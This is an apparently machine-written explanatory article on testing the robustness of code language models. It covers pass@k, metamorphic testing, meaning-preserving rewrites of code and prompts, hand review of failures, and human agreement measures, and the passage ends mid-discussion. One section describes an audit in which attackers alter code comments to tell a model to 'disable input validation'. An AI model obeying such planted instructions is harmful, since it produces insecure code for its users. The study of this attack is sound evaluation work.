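# Combining pass rates with hand analysis of failures when testing the robustness of code language models

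## How code models are scored and why people also read the failures

A code language model writes, completes or repairs program code. Some draft one function at a time. Others work as coding agents, running in a loop with tools that let them search a repository (the full collection of a project's files), edit files and run tests. The software that supplies the tools and manages the model's context is called the scaffold. Researchers call a code language model robust if it keeps solving a task when someone words the task differently or rewrites the surrounding code without changing what that code does. Robustness matters in practice because programmers rarely describe the same job in the same words, while a benchmark usually presents each task in a single form.

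Most robustness studies compare the share of a model's outputs that pass automatic tests before and after a change to its input. Many researchers also read some of the outputs by hand, because pass rates don't show what went wrong.

### From prompt to verdict

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) described a procedure that is still standard. Its benchmark, HumanEval, consists of 164 hand-written Python problems. Each prompt gives the opening line of a function and a docstring, a short description of what the function should do, often with an example or two. The model writes the rest. An evaluation program runs the function in a sandbox, a sealed environment that protects the machine from faulty or malicious code, and applies unit tests, which check the function's behavior on chosen inputs. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem,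 and an output must get all of them right to pass.

The older method of scoring code models compares their output with a reference solution. But very different programs can do the same thing, and a program that differs from the reference by one symbol can be wrong. Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs often scored higher on textual overlap than correct ones.

Coding agents are also scored by running tests, but on a larger scale. In SWE-bench, a widely used family of benchmarks, the agent receives a real project and a description of a problem to fix. Its edit must make a group of failing tests pass without breaking a second group that passed on the original code.

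### Pass@k

A model that samples its output can answer the same prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time. On three of the example problems in HumanEval, a single output from the largest Codex model had a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 chance of passing. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k outputs passes, averaged over all problems. Pass@1 is the plain pass rate.

Drawing exactly k outputs per problem and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n, counted the c outputs that passed, and computed for each problem

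pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k outputs that contain nothing but failures. Take n = 10 and c = 3:

- For k = 1, the estimate is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30.
- For k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible selections, of which C(7, 5) = 21 contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917.

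The estimator above is unbiased, and recent work such as *CodeForge-MA* (2026) still uses it. A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, uses the pass rate of 0.3 directly and gives 0.832, but its estimates are too low on average.

The choice of k affects how fragile a model looks. Suppose a change to the prompt cuts the number of passing outputs from six to five out of ten. Pass@1 falls by 10 percentage points, a drop that a programmer who takes the first answer would notice, but pass@5 falls only from 1 to 0.996.

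### Rewording the task

A perturbation is a deliberate change to the prompt or to the code the model is given. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, an early benchmark of such changes, show a case that fits in two lines. The prompt asks for a function to determine whether all the numbers in a list are different, and InCoder-6B, a small code model of the time, completes it correctly:

```python
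def test_distinct(data):
    return len(set(data)) == len(data)
```

Turning the list into a set removes duplicates, so the set and the list have the same length only if the list had no duplicates. The researchers then used software to translate the description into another language and back, which produced a request to check if all numbers "differ from each other". For this prompt the model wrote `!=` in place of `==`, so the new function returns True exactly when it should return False. Both prompts contained a worked example, the list 1, 5, 7, 9 with the answer True, but the second function returns False for that list.

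The rewording is a meaning-preserving perturbation (many papers write "semantics-preserving") because it leaves the task unchanged, so the same outputs count as correct. The robustness drop is the pass rate on a benchmark's original inputs minus the pass rate on the perturbed ones. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), rewriting whole repositories without changing their behavior lowered pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, by 6.0 to 14.4 points, depending on the model.

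The reasoning behind such comparisons comes from ordinary software testing, where often nobody knows the right output. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, gave the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. Checking by hand that a route is the shortest is hardly feasible. But if every link can carry traffic both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so the tester can swap the points, run the program again and compare the results. If the tester splits the route at a point along the way, the shortest distances for the two parts must also add up to the total. In their example, a program with a mistake in one line returned a plausible distance of 34, and these follow-up queries together exposed the mistake without anyone working out the right answer.

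Metamorphic testing checks a program against a known link between its inputs and their outputs, called a metamorphic relation. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, defines the relation as a necessary property of a correct program. For a code language model, a typical relation is that two wordings of one task should yield programs that behave alike. If the programs behave differently, at least one is wrong, though the relation alone does not show which. Programs that behave alike may also both be wrong in the same way. Robustness benchmarks get around this by keeping the unit tests. For instance, in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025) ran the same tests on the code generated from the original and perturbed prompts.

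### What a pass rate leaves out

A pass rate shows how often a model's outputs pass, but not why the others fail. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) planted unused lines of code in repositories and then had coding agents fix known problems there. In one run, the agent searched for a keyword from the problem description and was misled by several planted lines that contained the same word. Another agent looked up the project's history, saw that the latest change had introduced the odd code, and undid that change. These two behaviors call for different remedies, but a table of pass rates cannot distinguish them.

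The pass rate also does not show whether the tests were right. Rabbi and colleagues describe a Java function that should return the distinct elements of a list in sorted order. The model's code removes the duplicates but never sorts. It passes the benchmark's example, a list of small non-negative numbers, because Java's set happens to return them in order, but it returns a list of negative numbers in the wrong order. Wrong code that the tests accept is called a false pass. This one was caught only by EvalPlus, an extension of HumanEval with an average of 764.1 tests per problem. A false fail is correct code that the tests reject. Chen, Tworek and colleagues encountered this risk when they collected additional problems for training. Some prompts left part of the task unstated, so a valid solution could fail. More tests of the same kind do not always help, since some failures involve things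 the tests do not measure. *SWE-Shift* (2026), which changes an agent's working environment halfway through a task, found that agents repeatedly failed to preserve valid work or recover from the change, and that the original tests can miss these failures.

A model that fails on a perturbed problem may have done nothing wrong, because the perturbation itself can change the task. One of the automatic rewordings in *ReCode* replaces words with synonyms, and in one prompt it turned "string", the programmer's term for a piece of text, into "chain". A person has to judge whether that is still the same task, since test results can't settle it. Changes to code can have the same problem. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen, 2025) examined 39 transformations that four publications had presented as meaning-preserving, applying each one and checking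 up to 20 of the resulting functions by hand. It found that 23 of the 39 transformations changed what the code does.

### What hand review adds, and what it costs

In a hand review, a person reads an output or a run and judges it by stated criteria. The reviewer can recognize a correct program that the tests reject, notice that a prompt has become ambiguous, and describe the mistake. Chen, Tworek and colleagues trained a model to write docstrings for existing code and had to grade the results by hand because no automatic test could. They counted a docstring as correct if it specified the code uniquely and accurately. The most common faults they found were that the model left out an important detail, such as a required number of decimal places, or invented a problem from the function's name.

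Reading outputs by hand is slow, so people can check only a small number. "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" drew 200 outputs per problem for generated code but graded only 10 per problem for docstrings, 1,640 in all, because grading them took so long. The gap is wider with agents, since a run can involve many steps. Mahmud and colleagues counted the results of 17,280 runs and read 20. Twenty runs are enough to show that a kind of failure occurs, but they give only a rough idea of how often. Even if a reader picked the 20 at random and found the same fault in four, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true share would run from about 6 to 44 percent.

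Unit tests seldom check whether an attacker could abuse a function that returns the right answers, so researchers studying security often run a static analyzer after the tests and before reading the code by hand. Static analyzers search source code for risky patterns without running it, and common ones include CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit. They usually label their findings with a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of security weakness. For example, CWE-89 is SQL injection, in which text typed by a user becomes part of a database command.

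Precision and recall describe how far to trust a tool of this kind. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real, and recall is the share of real problems that it finds. Zheng and colleagues cite a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.48 for a method of detecting mismatches between documentation and program behavior. At those values, 28 of every 100 alarms are false, and the method misses slightly more than half of the real mismatches. Both measures also apply to unit tests if we treat the tests as detectors of wrong code. False fails lower their precision, and false passes lower their recall.

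Both figures need a true answer to compare with, and that answer usually comes from human reviewers, who can disagree. Simple percentage agreement flatters them, because two people who label at random will often coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each label. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 outputs, each calls 25 of them wrong, and they agree on 80. By chance they would agree on 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625 of the outputs, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.625) / 0.375, or about 0.47. The correction for chance is large when one label is rare. If each reviewer calls five outputs wrong, with no overlap, they still agree on 90 of 100, but kappa is slightly below zero.

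### Three judgements behind every robustness claim

Saying that a perturbation broke a model means judging that the task did not change, that the output was scored correctly, and that the perturbation caused the failure. A mistake in any of these judgements can create an apparent robustness drop or hide a real one.

For the list of distinct numbers, the first two are easy because both descriptions clearly ask for the same thing and the wrong function contradicts the example in its own prompt. Neither is obvious in a real repository. Mahmud and colleagues built their comparison so that the rewritten code should behave exactly like the original and face the same tests. They argue that one can attribute a change in the success rate to how the code is written only if both conditions hold.

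Cause is harder to establish from a single case because an agent's results vary from run to run, even on the same code. If an agent solves a task 80 percent of the time on both the original and the perturbed code, and is run once on each, there is a 16 percent chance (0.8 × 0.2) that it passes on the original and fails on the perturbed version even though the perturbation had no effect. Reading the failed run can strengthen the evidence that the perturbation caused the failure, for instance if the agent plainly follows a planted line of code to the wrong file, but it cannot show that the agent would have succeeded without that line.

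Repeated runs can separate the effect of rewriting code from chance, at least on average. Mahmud and colleagues ran each agent 20 times on every original repository and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. Even then, the pass rate on a single task had to change by roughly 25 points to stand out from chance, and only 14 of the 432 combinations of task, agent and scaffold showed a change that large. They therefore base their claims on averages over 26 or 28 tasks. The largest drop in these averages was 6.7 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark.

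## What it means for a perturbation to leave the task unchanged

Perturbations often lower the pass rate by only a few percentage points, so a small number that accidentally change the task can distort the measured drop. Researchers can define an unchanged task exactly for code, although they can't fully check that a rewrite meets the definition. They have no agreed definition for prompts in ordinary language.

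### Equivalent code

Mahmud and colleagues call two repositories observationally equivalent if their code behaves the same on every possible input. Both must return the same value or raise the same exception, and have the same effects on the outside world, such as the files they write. If one halts, so must the other. Equivalent repositories can still differ in how their code looks and how long it takes to run.

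A transformation is a rule that rewrites code wherever a certain pattern occurs. It is defined as semantics-preserving only if the rewritten repository is equivalent to the original for every repository, every source file, and every choice of matching places. Even a rare counterexample therefore disqualifies a rule.

Equivalence is transitive. If A behaves like B on every input, and B behaves like C, then A behaves like C. For a chain of transformations t₁, t₂, …, tₘ applied to a repository C, this gives

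C ≡ t₁(C) ≡ t₂(t₁(C)) ≡ … ≡ tₘ(…t₁(C)…)

so the last version is equivalent to the first. This matters because each of their variants combines three transformations and can contain thousands of rewritten places. They need to justify each rule, but not each combination. A looser standard such as "almost the same behavior" would not allow this, since many small differences can add up to a large one.

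The rewriting must also leave the test files unchanged. Otherwise, a change in an agent's success could come from the altered tests. It must preserve the bug that the agent has to fix, because an equivalent repository has the same faults as the original. Tests that failed because of the bug should still fail.

Mahmud and colleagues generate their variants with programs in VDL, a small language they designed. Only one VDL instruction can alter a repository, and it can only apply a transformation from a fixed catalogue to a source file. In Proposition 1, they show that every repository such a program can produce has the same files and the same test files as the original, and is observationally equivalent to it. They prove this one construct at a time. Drawing a random number or storing a value leaves the repository unchanged. A transformation changes the contents of one source file and, by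 definition, preserves behavior. Sequences, branches and loops only combine finitely many such steps, so equivalence follows by transitivity. The proof assumes that every transformation in the catalogue preserves semantics, which is the hard part to establish.

When a perturbed repository is equivalent to the original, the same behavior counts as correct in both, but achieving it can take more work in the perturbed one. For example, one transformation writes out the first pass of a `while` loop separately, so the loop body appears twice. If the bug is in that body, a patch has to correct both copies or merge them.

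### Rewrites that look safe

Most of these rules come from earlier work on short, self-contained functions. In a repository, whether a rewrite is safe can depend on code in another file. Even within one function, a rule can miss a case. Hort and colleagues describe a faulty rule for C that moves a variable's declaration into the loop that uses it. If a later loop uses the same variable, the variable is no longer declared there. They note that the code for which the original researchers wrote their rules may not have contained such cases.

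Swapping the operands of an addition doesn't change the result for numbers, but it can for other types. Python also uses the plus sign to join strings, so `"data" + ".csv"` gives `data.csv` and the swapped version gives `.csvdata`. Order also matters when joining lists, and programmers can define addition for their own types however they like. Python code rarely states the types of its variables, so Mahmud and colleagues use a tool that tries to infer them. Their rule swaps the operands only if the tool can establish that both have types for which the order doesn't matter. The rule never swaps the two sides of `and` or `or`, because Python evaluates the left side first and may not evaluate the right.

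Another rule replaces a `for` loop with a longer form that fetches the items one at a time. In simplified form, a loop that calls `ship(item)` for each item in `orders` becomes:

```python
source = iter(orders)
while True:
    try:
        item = next(source)
    except StopIteration:
        break
    ship(item)
```

The new loop uses the name `iter`, which the original loop does not. If the programmer has defined another function called `iter` elsewhere in the module, the new loop calls that function and may behave differently. The rule therefore skips any loop where the surrounding code redefines `iter`, `next` or `StopIteration`. The rule also has to add parentheses when it converts a loop such as `for x in a, b`. That loop goes over two items, but `iter(a, b)` means "call `a` repeatedly until it returns `b`", so the rule writes `iter((a, b))`.

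Some programs inspect themselves while running. In Python, `locals()` returns the variables of the current function, labelled by name:

```python
def greet():
    name = "Ada"
    return "Hello {name}".format(**locals())
```

If a function fills a template from `locals()` and a tool renames its variable `name` to `title`, the function crashes because the template still refers to `name`. Adding an unused variable can also change a function's output, for instance if the function returns everything in `locals()`. Mahmud and colleagues do not insert unused assignments into functions that inspect their own variables. Their renaming rule also has many exclusions, including parameters, variables passed to other functions and variables assigned more than once. But these exclusions do not mention `locals()`, so the rule as described would allow the rename above.

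Classes can also inspect themselves. If a command-line program turns every method of a class into a command, adding a method that does nothing gives the program a new command. The rule for adding dead methods skips classes that use the common mechanisms for this kind of inspection, classes built on frameworks that restrict what a class may contain, and classes that already declare something under the new name. As described, though, the last check does not cover inherited names. If a class inherits a working `save` method and the rule adds an empty `save`, Python will use the empty one. Such a clash is plausible because the rule takes its method names from the description of the problem that the agent has to fix.

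The other ten transformations in the catalogue have restrictions of their own:

| Transformation | What it does | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| If Else Switcher | Negates a condition and swaps the two branches | Needs a direct `else` branch |
| And Condition Splitter | Turns `if A and B` into two nested `if` statements | Copies any `else` branch to both levels |
| Comparison Swapper | Turns `a < b` into `b > a` | Skips chains such as `a < b < c` |
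| While Loop Unrolling | Writes out the first pass of a loop separately | Skips loops with an `else` clause |
| Double Negation Injector | Puts `not not` in front of a condition | Skips conditions that already begin with a negation of the whole |
| If True Wrapper | Puts a block under a condition that always holds | Only blocks of 5 to 100 lines |
| Try Except Injector | Catches exceptions and raises them again | Skips code that redefines `Exception` |
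| Dead Code Injector | Inserts a block that never runs | Goes after a docstring, never before it |
| Dead String Assignment | Stores a keyword from the problem description in an unused variable | Skips functions that inspect their own variables |
| String Literal Splitter | Turns `"timeout"` into `"time" + "out"` | Skips very short strings and type annotations |

This caution makes the test milder. The renaming rule leaves out variables that the code passes to a function or uses to look up an item, and the names of these variables are often the most informative to a reader.

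### Evidence that the rules work

Mahmud and colleagues checked their catalogue by differential testing, which means running the same tests on two versions of a program and comparing the outcomes. They used three projects: SymPy, which does symbolic mathematics (12,994 tests), sqlfluff, which checks database code (10,060 tests), and xarray, which handles labelled arrays of data (19,917 tests). They applied each of the 14 transformations separately, everywhere it could apply, so they could have traced any changed outcome to a single transformation. No transformation changed the outcome of any of the 42,971 tests.

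Before giving a variant to an agent, they also ran the task's tests on it and kept it only if each test had the same result as on the original.

They describe these checks as evidence, not proof. The definition covers every input and repository, but the tests cover only some inputs in three projects. A test can't reveal a change in code it never runs or in a result it doesn't check. The differential tests also applied each rule to unmodified projects, but the argument from transitivity holds only if the second rule is safe on code that the first has already rewritten. The check on each finished variant covers combinations of rules, but only with that task's tests.

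That second check can miss a faulty rewrite. Tests that fail because of the original bug will fail both before and after the rewrite, even if the rewrite gives them a second reason to fail. An agent that fixed the original bug would then still fail those tests, and its failure would look like fragility. Researchers could catch many such cases by applying the same rewrites to the repaired repository and running the tests there.

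The evidence is still much stronger than a claim that a rule looks safe. Hort and colleagues exposed many faulty rules with only small hand checks, so serious faults tend to show up quickly when somebody looks. They recommend that a shared library of transformations come with proofs of correctness. Until such a library exists, a robustness study of code should at least state the conditions under which each rule applies and which tests its variants passed.

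### Equivalent prompts

A prompt doesn't run, so it has no behavior to compare. But it does ask for a program that behaves in a certain way, and this suggests three possible definitions. Two prompts could count as the same task if:

- exactly the same programs would be acceptable answers to both;
- competent programmers would understand both in the same way;
- the same reference tests decide whether an answer to either is correct.

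Comparing acceptable programs comes closest to what "meaning-preserving" is supposed to mean. If A(p) is the set of programs that satisfy prompt p, a rewording p′ preserves the task when A(p) = A(p′). But nobody can write out the set, and people may disagree about what belongs in it. Researchers can also ask programmers how they read a prompt, and some have collected ratings of perturbed prompts for this purpose. Reusing the original tests takes the least effort and is the usual choice in benchmarks. On its own, it doesn't show that the rewording preserved the task, because a researcher can attach the same tests to any text.

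The three definitions agree when the prompt is clear and the paraphrase is careful. They differ when the original prompt is ambiguous but contains a worked example that settles the ambiguity. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt that asks for a function to remove "repeating" connections from a network. Given the connections A–B, B–C and A–B, a programmer could delete both copies of A–B and return only B–C, or delete just the extra copy and return A–B and B–C. The worked example in the prompt supports deleting both. Jia and colleagues sampled 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3, and all 20 kept one copy, contradicting the example. When the prompt also said to keep only connections that appear exactly once, the model got it right every time.

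If the example is binding, the added sentence doesn't change the task, because only programs that delete both copies were ever acceptable. The reference tests also stay the same. But some programmers would have skimmed the original prompt and kept one copy, so in practice the added sentence changes how some of them read it. Suppose a researcher instead perturbs the original by deleting the example. Keeping one copy becomes a reasonable answer, so more programs are acceptable, and readers lose the only clue to what the author wanted. But the tests haven't changed, so every program that keeps one copy still fails. A model could therefore show a drop in robustness while giving a sensible answer to each prompt.

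Another prompt from the same study asks for the surface area of a pyramid, given its base and height. Most people would take "height" to mean the vertical height, but the expected answer in the worked example uses the slant height, measured along a face. With a square base of side 3 and a height of 4, the slant reading gives an area of 33 and the vertical reading gives about 34.6, a difference small enough that the mistake is easy to miss. An existing method asks the model to analyze the example, but the resulting analysis attributed the difference to rounding, and none of the method's programs passed. The ordinary reading of this prompt conflicts with the tests even before any perturbation.

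One prompt contains the instructions "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". DeepSeek-V3 carried out both steps in order in 10 percent of its programs and swapped the case of consonants alone in the other 90 percent. Adding "Additionally" between the two instructions raised the share of correct programs to 100 percent. If the example is binding, the two versions pose the same task and the increase is a striking case of fragility, but if it isn't, the added word made the task clearer.

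It would be convenient to detect ambiguity automatically, by drawing several programs for the same prompt and checking whether they behave alike. Jia and colleagues sort the programs into groups with the same behavior and compute the semantic entropy

SE = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of programs in group i. The entropy is zero if all the programs behave alike and grows as they spread over more groups. For the prompt about letters, the shares of 0.1 and 0.9 give about 0.33, using natural logarithms. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, labels a prompt ambiguous whenever the entropy is above zero. But the prompt about connections has an entropy of exactly zero, because all 20 programs made the same choice. Agreement among a model's outputs shows that the model has a settled interpretation, which need not be the only reasonable one. Jia and colleagues therefore also measure how many of the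 worked examples the programs satisfy. That catches the prompt about connections, but it can't help with a prompt that has no examples.

Unclear wording is common enough to affect benchmark scores. A tool called SpecFix edited about 24 percent of the prompts in extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, and raised overall pass@1 by 4.3 percentage points. It made these edits because of how models behaved, so the figure does not mean that people would find a quarter of the prompts unclear. Still, the gain is about as large as many reported robustness drops. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) presents a benchmark of 1,304 tasks and 5,216 deliberately ambiguous versions of them. It reports that models often write incompatible programs when given the same ambiguous prompt more than once, so two outputs can differ even when the researcher has changed nothing.

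A claim about robustness to prompt changes is safest when the original prompt has one reasonable reading and the perturbed version keeps every worked example. If the original is ambiguous, the pass rate may change only because the model has switched from one legitimate reading to another.

### Keeping the function but changing the security request

A change can preserve one property of a text and alter another. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. The program should give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" the same label, although the sentences differ slightly in meaning. Whether a perturbation preserves the task depends on what the researcher checks in the output.

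The distinction between preserving the correct answer and preserving the code's behavior is particularly important for security. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) studies models that decide whether a function contains a security flaw. The paper calls a transformation semantic preserving if it leaves the correct answer unchanged for the code in the paper's dataset. A rewrite that changed what a function returns but left its flaw in place would meet this definition, but would not be observationally equivalent to the original. A rewrite can also introduce a flaw without changing what a function returns. A password check that stops at the first wrong character returns the same result as one that always examines every character, but its running time can help an attacker guess the password. The two checks are observationally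 equivalent unless running time counts as an effect on the outside world.

Prompts raise a further problem because they can contain requests about security. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, audited methods meant to make models write secure code. One of their perturbations changes an instruction such as "validate inputs" to "disable input validation" but keeps the tests the same. For SVEN, which steers a model with a learned prefix, the share of outputs that passed a security check fell by 13 points from 93.7 percent. For SafeCoder, which trains the model further on secure code, the share fell from 89.0 to 80.6 percent. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues interpret these drops as a lack of robustness.

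A model that omits validation after being told to disable it may just be following instructions. The original and perturbed prompts have different sets of acceptable programs, even if the required function is identical, so the perturbation does not preserve the task. Tessa and colleagues include it because they imagine an attacker who can alter the comments that a model reads, and a method meant to produce secure code should arguably withstand such an attack. In that case, the experiment measures resistance to harmful instructions rather than robustness to rewording.

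Obedience may not be the whole explanation either. With SVEN's other prefix, which steers the model towards insecure code, the reversed instructions raised the share of secure outputs from 35.2 to 46.3 percent, the opposite of what simple obedience would produce. Perhaps the unusual comments weaken the effect of either prefix. Reading the outputs would help distinguish these explanations. If the model left out exactly the validation it was told to disable, it probably obeyed the comment. An unrelated flaw elsewhere in the program would need another explanation.

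Experiments can also separate fragility from a response to changed meaning by comparing the effect of rewording a security instruction with the effect of reversing it. SafeCoder lost 8.4 points when the instructions were reversed and 2.7 points, about a third as much, when the comments were rewritten as a beginner's informal questions. The 2.7-point drop is the better estimate of fragility, provided that the informal versions kept every security instruction.

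### When the output should change

A model that ignored its input and always gave the same answer would be perfectly robust. To rule this out, researchers also need perturbations that change the meaning and should change the model's answer. Metamorphic testing allows for this because the known relation between two inputs can require the output to change in a predictable way.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code*, built the EMPICA framework around this pair of tests. They had four models, including GPT-3.5 and Code Llama, write solutions to the HumanEval problems in Java and Python. Each model then summarized its own code, suggested a name for the function, and predicted what the function would return. The researchers repeated these tasks after editing the code. Four kinds of edit were supposed to preserve its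 meaning, such as renaming variables or swapping the branches of an `if` statement. Four others were supposed to change it, such as negating a condition or replacing one arithmetic operator with another.

If oᵢ is the model's output for program i and oᵢ′ is its output for the edited version, the two scores are

robustness = (1/n) Σ sim(oᵢ, oᵢ′)

sensitivity = (1/n) Σ [1 − sim(oᵢ, oᵢ′)]

where sim is a similarity between 0 and 1. Nguyen and colleagues compute robustness on the preserving edits and sensitivity on the others, and a good model should score close to 1 on both. The results are easier to compare if both are written as the average amount of change in the output:

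| Task | Change after a preserving edit | Change after a meaning-changing edit |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize the code | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Name the function (Java) | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Name the function (Python) | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Predict the output | 0.36 | 0.47 |

When summarizing code, the models responded no more on average to edits that changed its meaning than to edits that preserved it. In one case, the researchers negated both conditions in a function that checks whether a number is prime. The new function returned false for every number from 2 upwards, but Code Llama still described it as a check for primes. In a study of robustness alone, this consistency would have counted in the model's favor. On the other tasks, the models responded more to changes of meaning, but only by 7 to 16 percentage points.

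The MBPP results on the project's page, *An Empirical Study on Capability of Code Large Language Models*, show how much the models depended on names. Renaming the variables changed the function name they suggested for 79 to 84 percent of the programs. Removing a condition, which can change what the program does, changed it for only 62 to 68 percent.

These models are now old, but the scores have problems that would affect newer models too. The study measures the similarity of two summaries with a model that turns sentences into vectors, which can rate summaries as similar when they use nearly the same words but say opposite things. For predicted outputs, a sensitivity of 1 is the wrong target because altered code can return the same output as the original. For example, both the original and altered prime checks return false for 4, so a model that predicts false both times is right. Some of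 the edits are also doubtful. The study treats reordering a function's parameters as meaning-preserving, but that is true only if every call to the function changes in the same way.

Comparing each output with a known correct answer avoids testing against the wrong target. Risse and Böhme did this for security with 26,200 C functions, half with a vulnerability and half with the same vulnerability repaired. A repair is often a small edit, but it reverses the correct answer. Six leading detection models of the time, trained on ordinary data, could not distinguish the two halves and on average did worse than random guessing.

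The same approach works for prompts if researchers change the reference tests to match the new wording. For example, a request to check whether all the numbers in a list are different could become a request to check whether they are all the same. A model that ignores the change and returns the same function will fail the new tests. Reversing a security instruction is also a test of this kind, but researchers must first decide whether the model should comply.

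## How people judged perturbed prompts and code

Researchers have asked people to compare reworded prompts with the originals, because nobody can prove that both ask for the same program. In the two main checks on code prompts, people found that between a tenth and a quarter of automatic rewordings changed the meaning, depending on the tool. People also judged naturalness, or how likely a perturbed prompt or program is to occur in ordinary programming work, and they agreed less about that.

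### Does the new wording keep the task?

For ReCode, Wang and colleagues recruited software engineers who had passed a coding interview in Python, and gave them practice rounds. Five people compared each of 150 pairs of original and perturbed prompts, 100 from MBPP and 50 from HumanEval. They scored a pair 1 if the perturbation kept the meaning exactly, 0.5 if it changed the meaning slightly and 0 if it changed it completely. The average score was 0.92 on both benchmarks, and for 90 percent of the pairs at least three of the five people chose 1.

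The average is hard to interpret because it could mean that 8 percent of the ratings were 0 or that 16 percent were 0.5. The majority vote is more useful because it counts prompts. With only 150 pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share without a majority for "exactly preserved" is about 6 to 16 percent. The scale also doesn't measure whether the same programs would still be correct. Changing "at least 4" to "more than 4" might seem slight to a rater, but it makes every correct program wrong.

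Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. Agreement on meaning was 0.52 overall, 0.66 on HumanEval and 0.46 on MBPP. Many MBPP tasks are a single sentence, which may leave more room for interpretation. They also compared each pair automatically with sentence vectors but considered the human ratings more reliable. The automatic method gave the function names `interperse` and `intErpErse` a similarity of 0.21, even though they differ only in capitalization.

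In *On the Robustness of Code Generation Techniques*, Mastropaolo, Pascarella and colleagues (2023) read every automatic paraphrase before using it to test GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They took one-sentence descriptions of 892 Java methods and paraphrased each with PEGASUS, a neural network trained for the task, and with a tool that translated the sentence into French and back. Two of the researchers independently judged each of the 1,683 new sentences, and a third settled disagreements.

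| | PEGASUS | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| New sentences produced | 891 | 792 |
| Judged equivalent | 666 | 688 |
| Judged not equivalent | 225 | 104 |
| Descriptions that received an equivalent paraphrase | 74.7% | 77.1% |
| Sentences on which the two readers disagreed | 11.9% | 16.5% |

Translation and PEGASUS look similar if we count descriptions, but translation often returned the original sentence unchanged. Of the new sentences it produced, 87 percent were equivalent, compared with 75 percent for PEGASUS. Translation also changed fewer words, so it was a less demanding test.

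Correcting for chance makes the readers' agreement look weaker, especially on translation. The readers disagreed on about 131 of the translated sentences, more than the 104 that the team finally rejected. If each reader used the two labels in about the same proportions as the final verdicts, Cohen's kappa was roughly 0.7 for PEGASUS and only 0.3 for translation. Perhaps small changes of wording leave subtler differences to judge. The 87 percent figure depends heavily on how the third reader settled the disputes.

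Copilot received only the paraphrases judged equivalent to the original descriptions, which excluded about a fifth of the automatic ones. The researchers also wrote a paraphrase of every description, but nobody checked these a second time. Because they could see each method's code as well as its description, they might have added details that the description left out.

### What the examples in ReCode show

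ReCode prints ten perturbed versions of one MBPP task, which asks for a function that uses a regular expression (a search pattern for text) to find all words of at least four characters in a string. Five of them show how differently a rewording can go wrong:

| Perturbation | Part of the new wording | Likely effect on a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | "which equal at least 4 character long in a chain" | Has to guess that "chain" means text |
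| Back-translation | "all words in a string at least 4 characters long" | Could think the string must be that long |
| Future tense | "which will be at least 4 characters long" | Understands it, but finds it odd |
| Random capitals | "WriTe a fUnctiOn to find" | Understands it, but would rarely see it |
| Typos | "which are ar leasy 4 characters long" | Understands it |

"Chain" is a synonym of "string" in ordinary English. Wang and colleagues tried to protect programming terms by excluding the names of functions, variables and types in the code from perturbation, but that filter evidently missed "string". The sentence alone no longer states the task, though a programmer could probably recover the meaning, because regular expressions search text and ReCode leaves the worked examples in its prompts unchanged.

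The task about distinct numbers has the opposite problem, in that the original wording was the garbled version. InCoder-6B solved the task with that wording and failed after back-translation. The original prompt asks whether all the numbers "are different from each other are not", presumably a slip for "or not". The same text appears in a copy of MBPP on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, and *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* (2022) carried the error over into a JavaScript version of the task.

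Only the examples settle what the original means, because they give True for lists without duplicates and False for 2, 4, 5, 5, 7, 9. Translation into German and back removed the stray words and left a clear sentence. A rater who compares only the sentences could reasonably say that the meaning changed, but one who also reads the examples should say that the task stayed the same. Since the new sentence is clear, its wording doesn't explain the model's failure. The model may have seen the original, including the stray words, in its training data.

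Similarity ratings can't reveal a defect that was already in the original prompt. To find such defects, researchers would have to ask people to read each original prompt by itself first and note which ones make sense only with their examples.

### Rewrites by language models

Recent studies often have a language model write the new prompts, which produces more fluent text than swapping synonyms. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to turn the formal problem statements of SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro into casual requests. They told the model to keep code, error messages and file paths intact.

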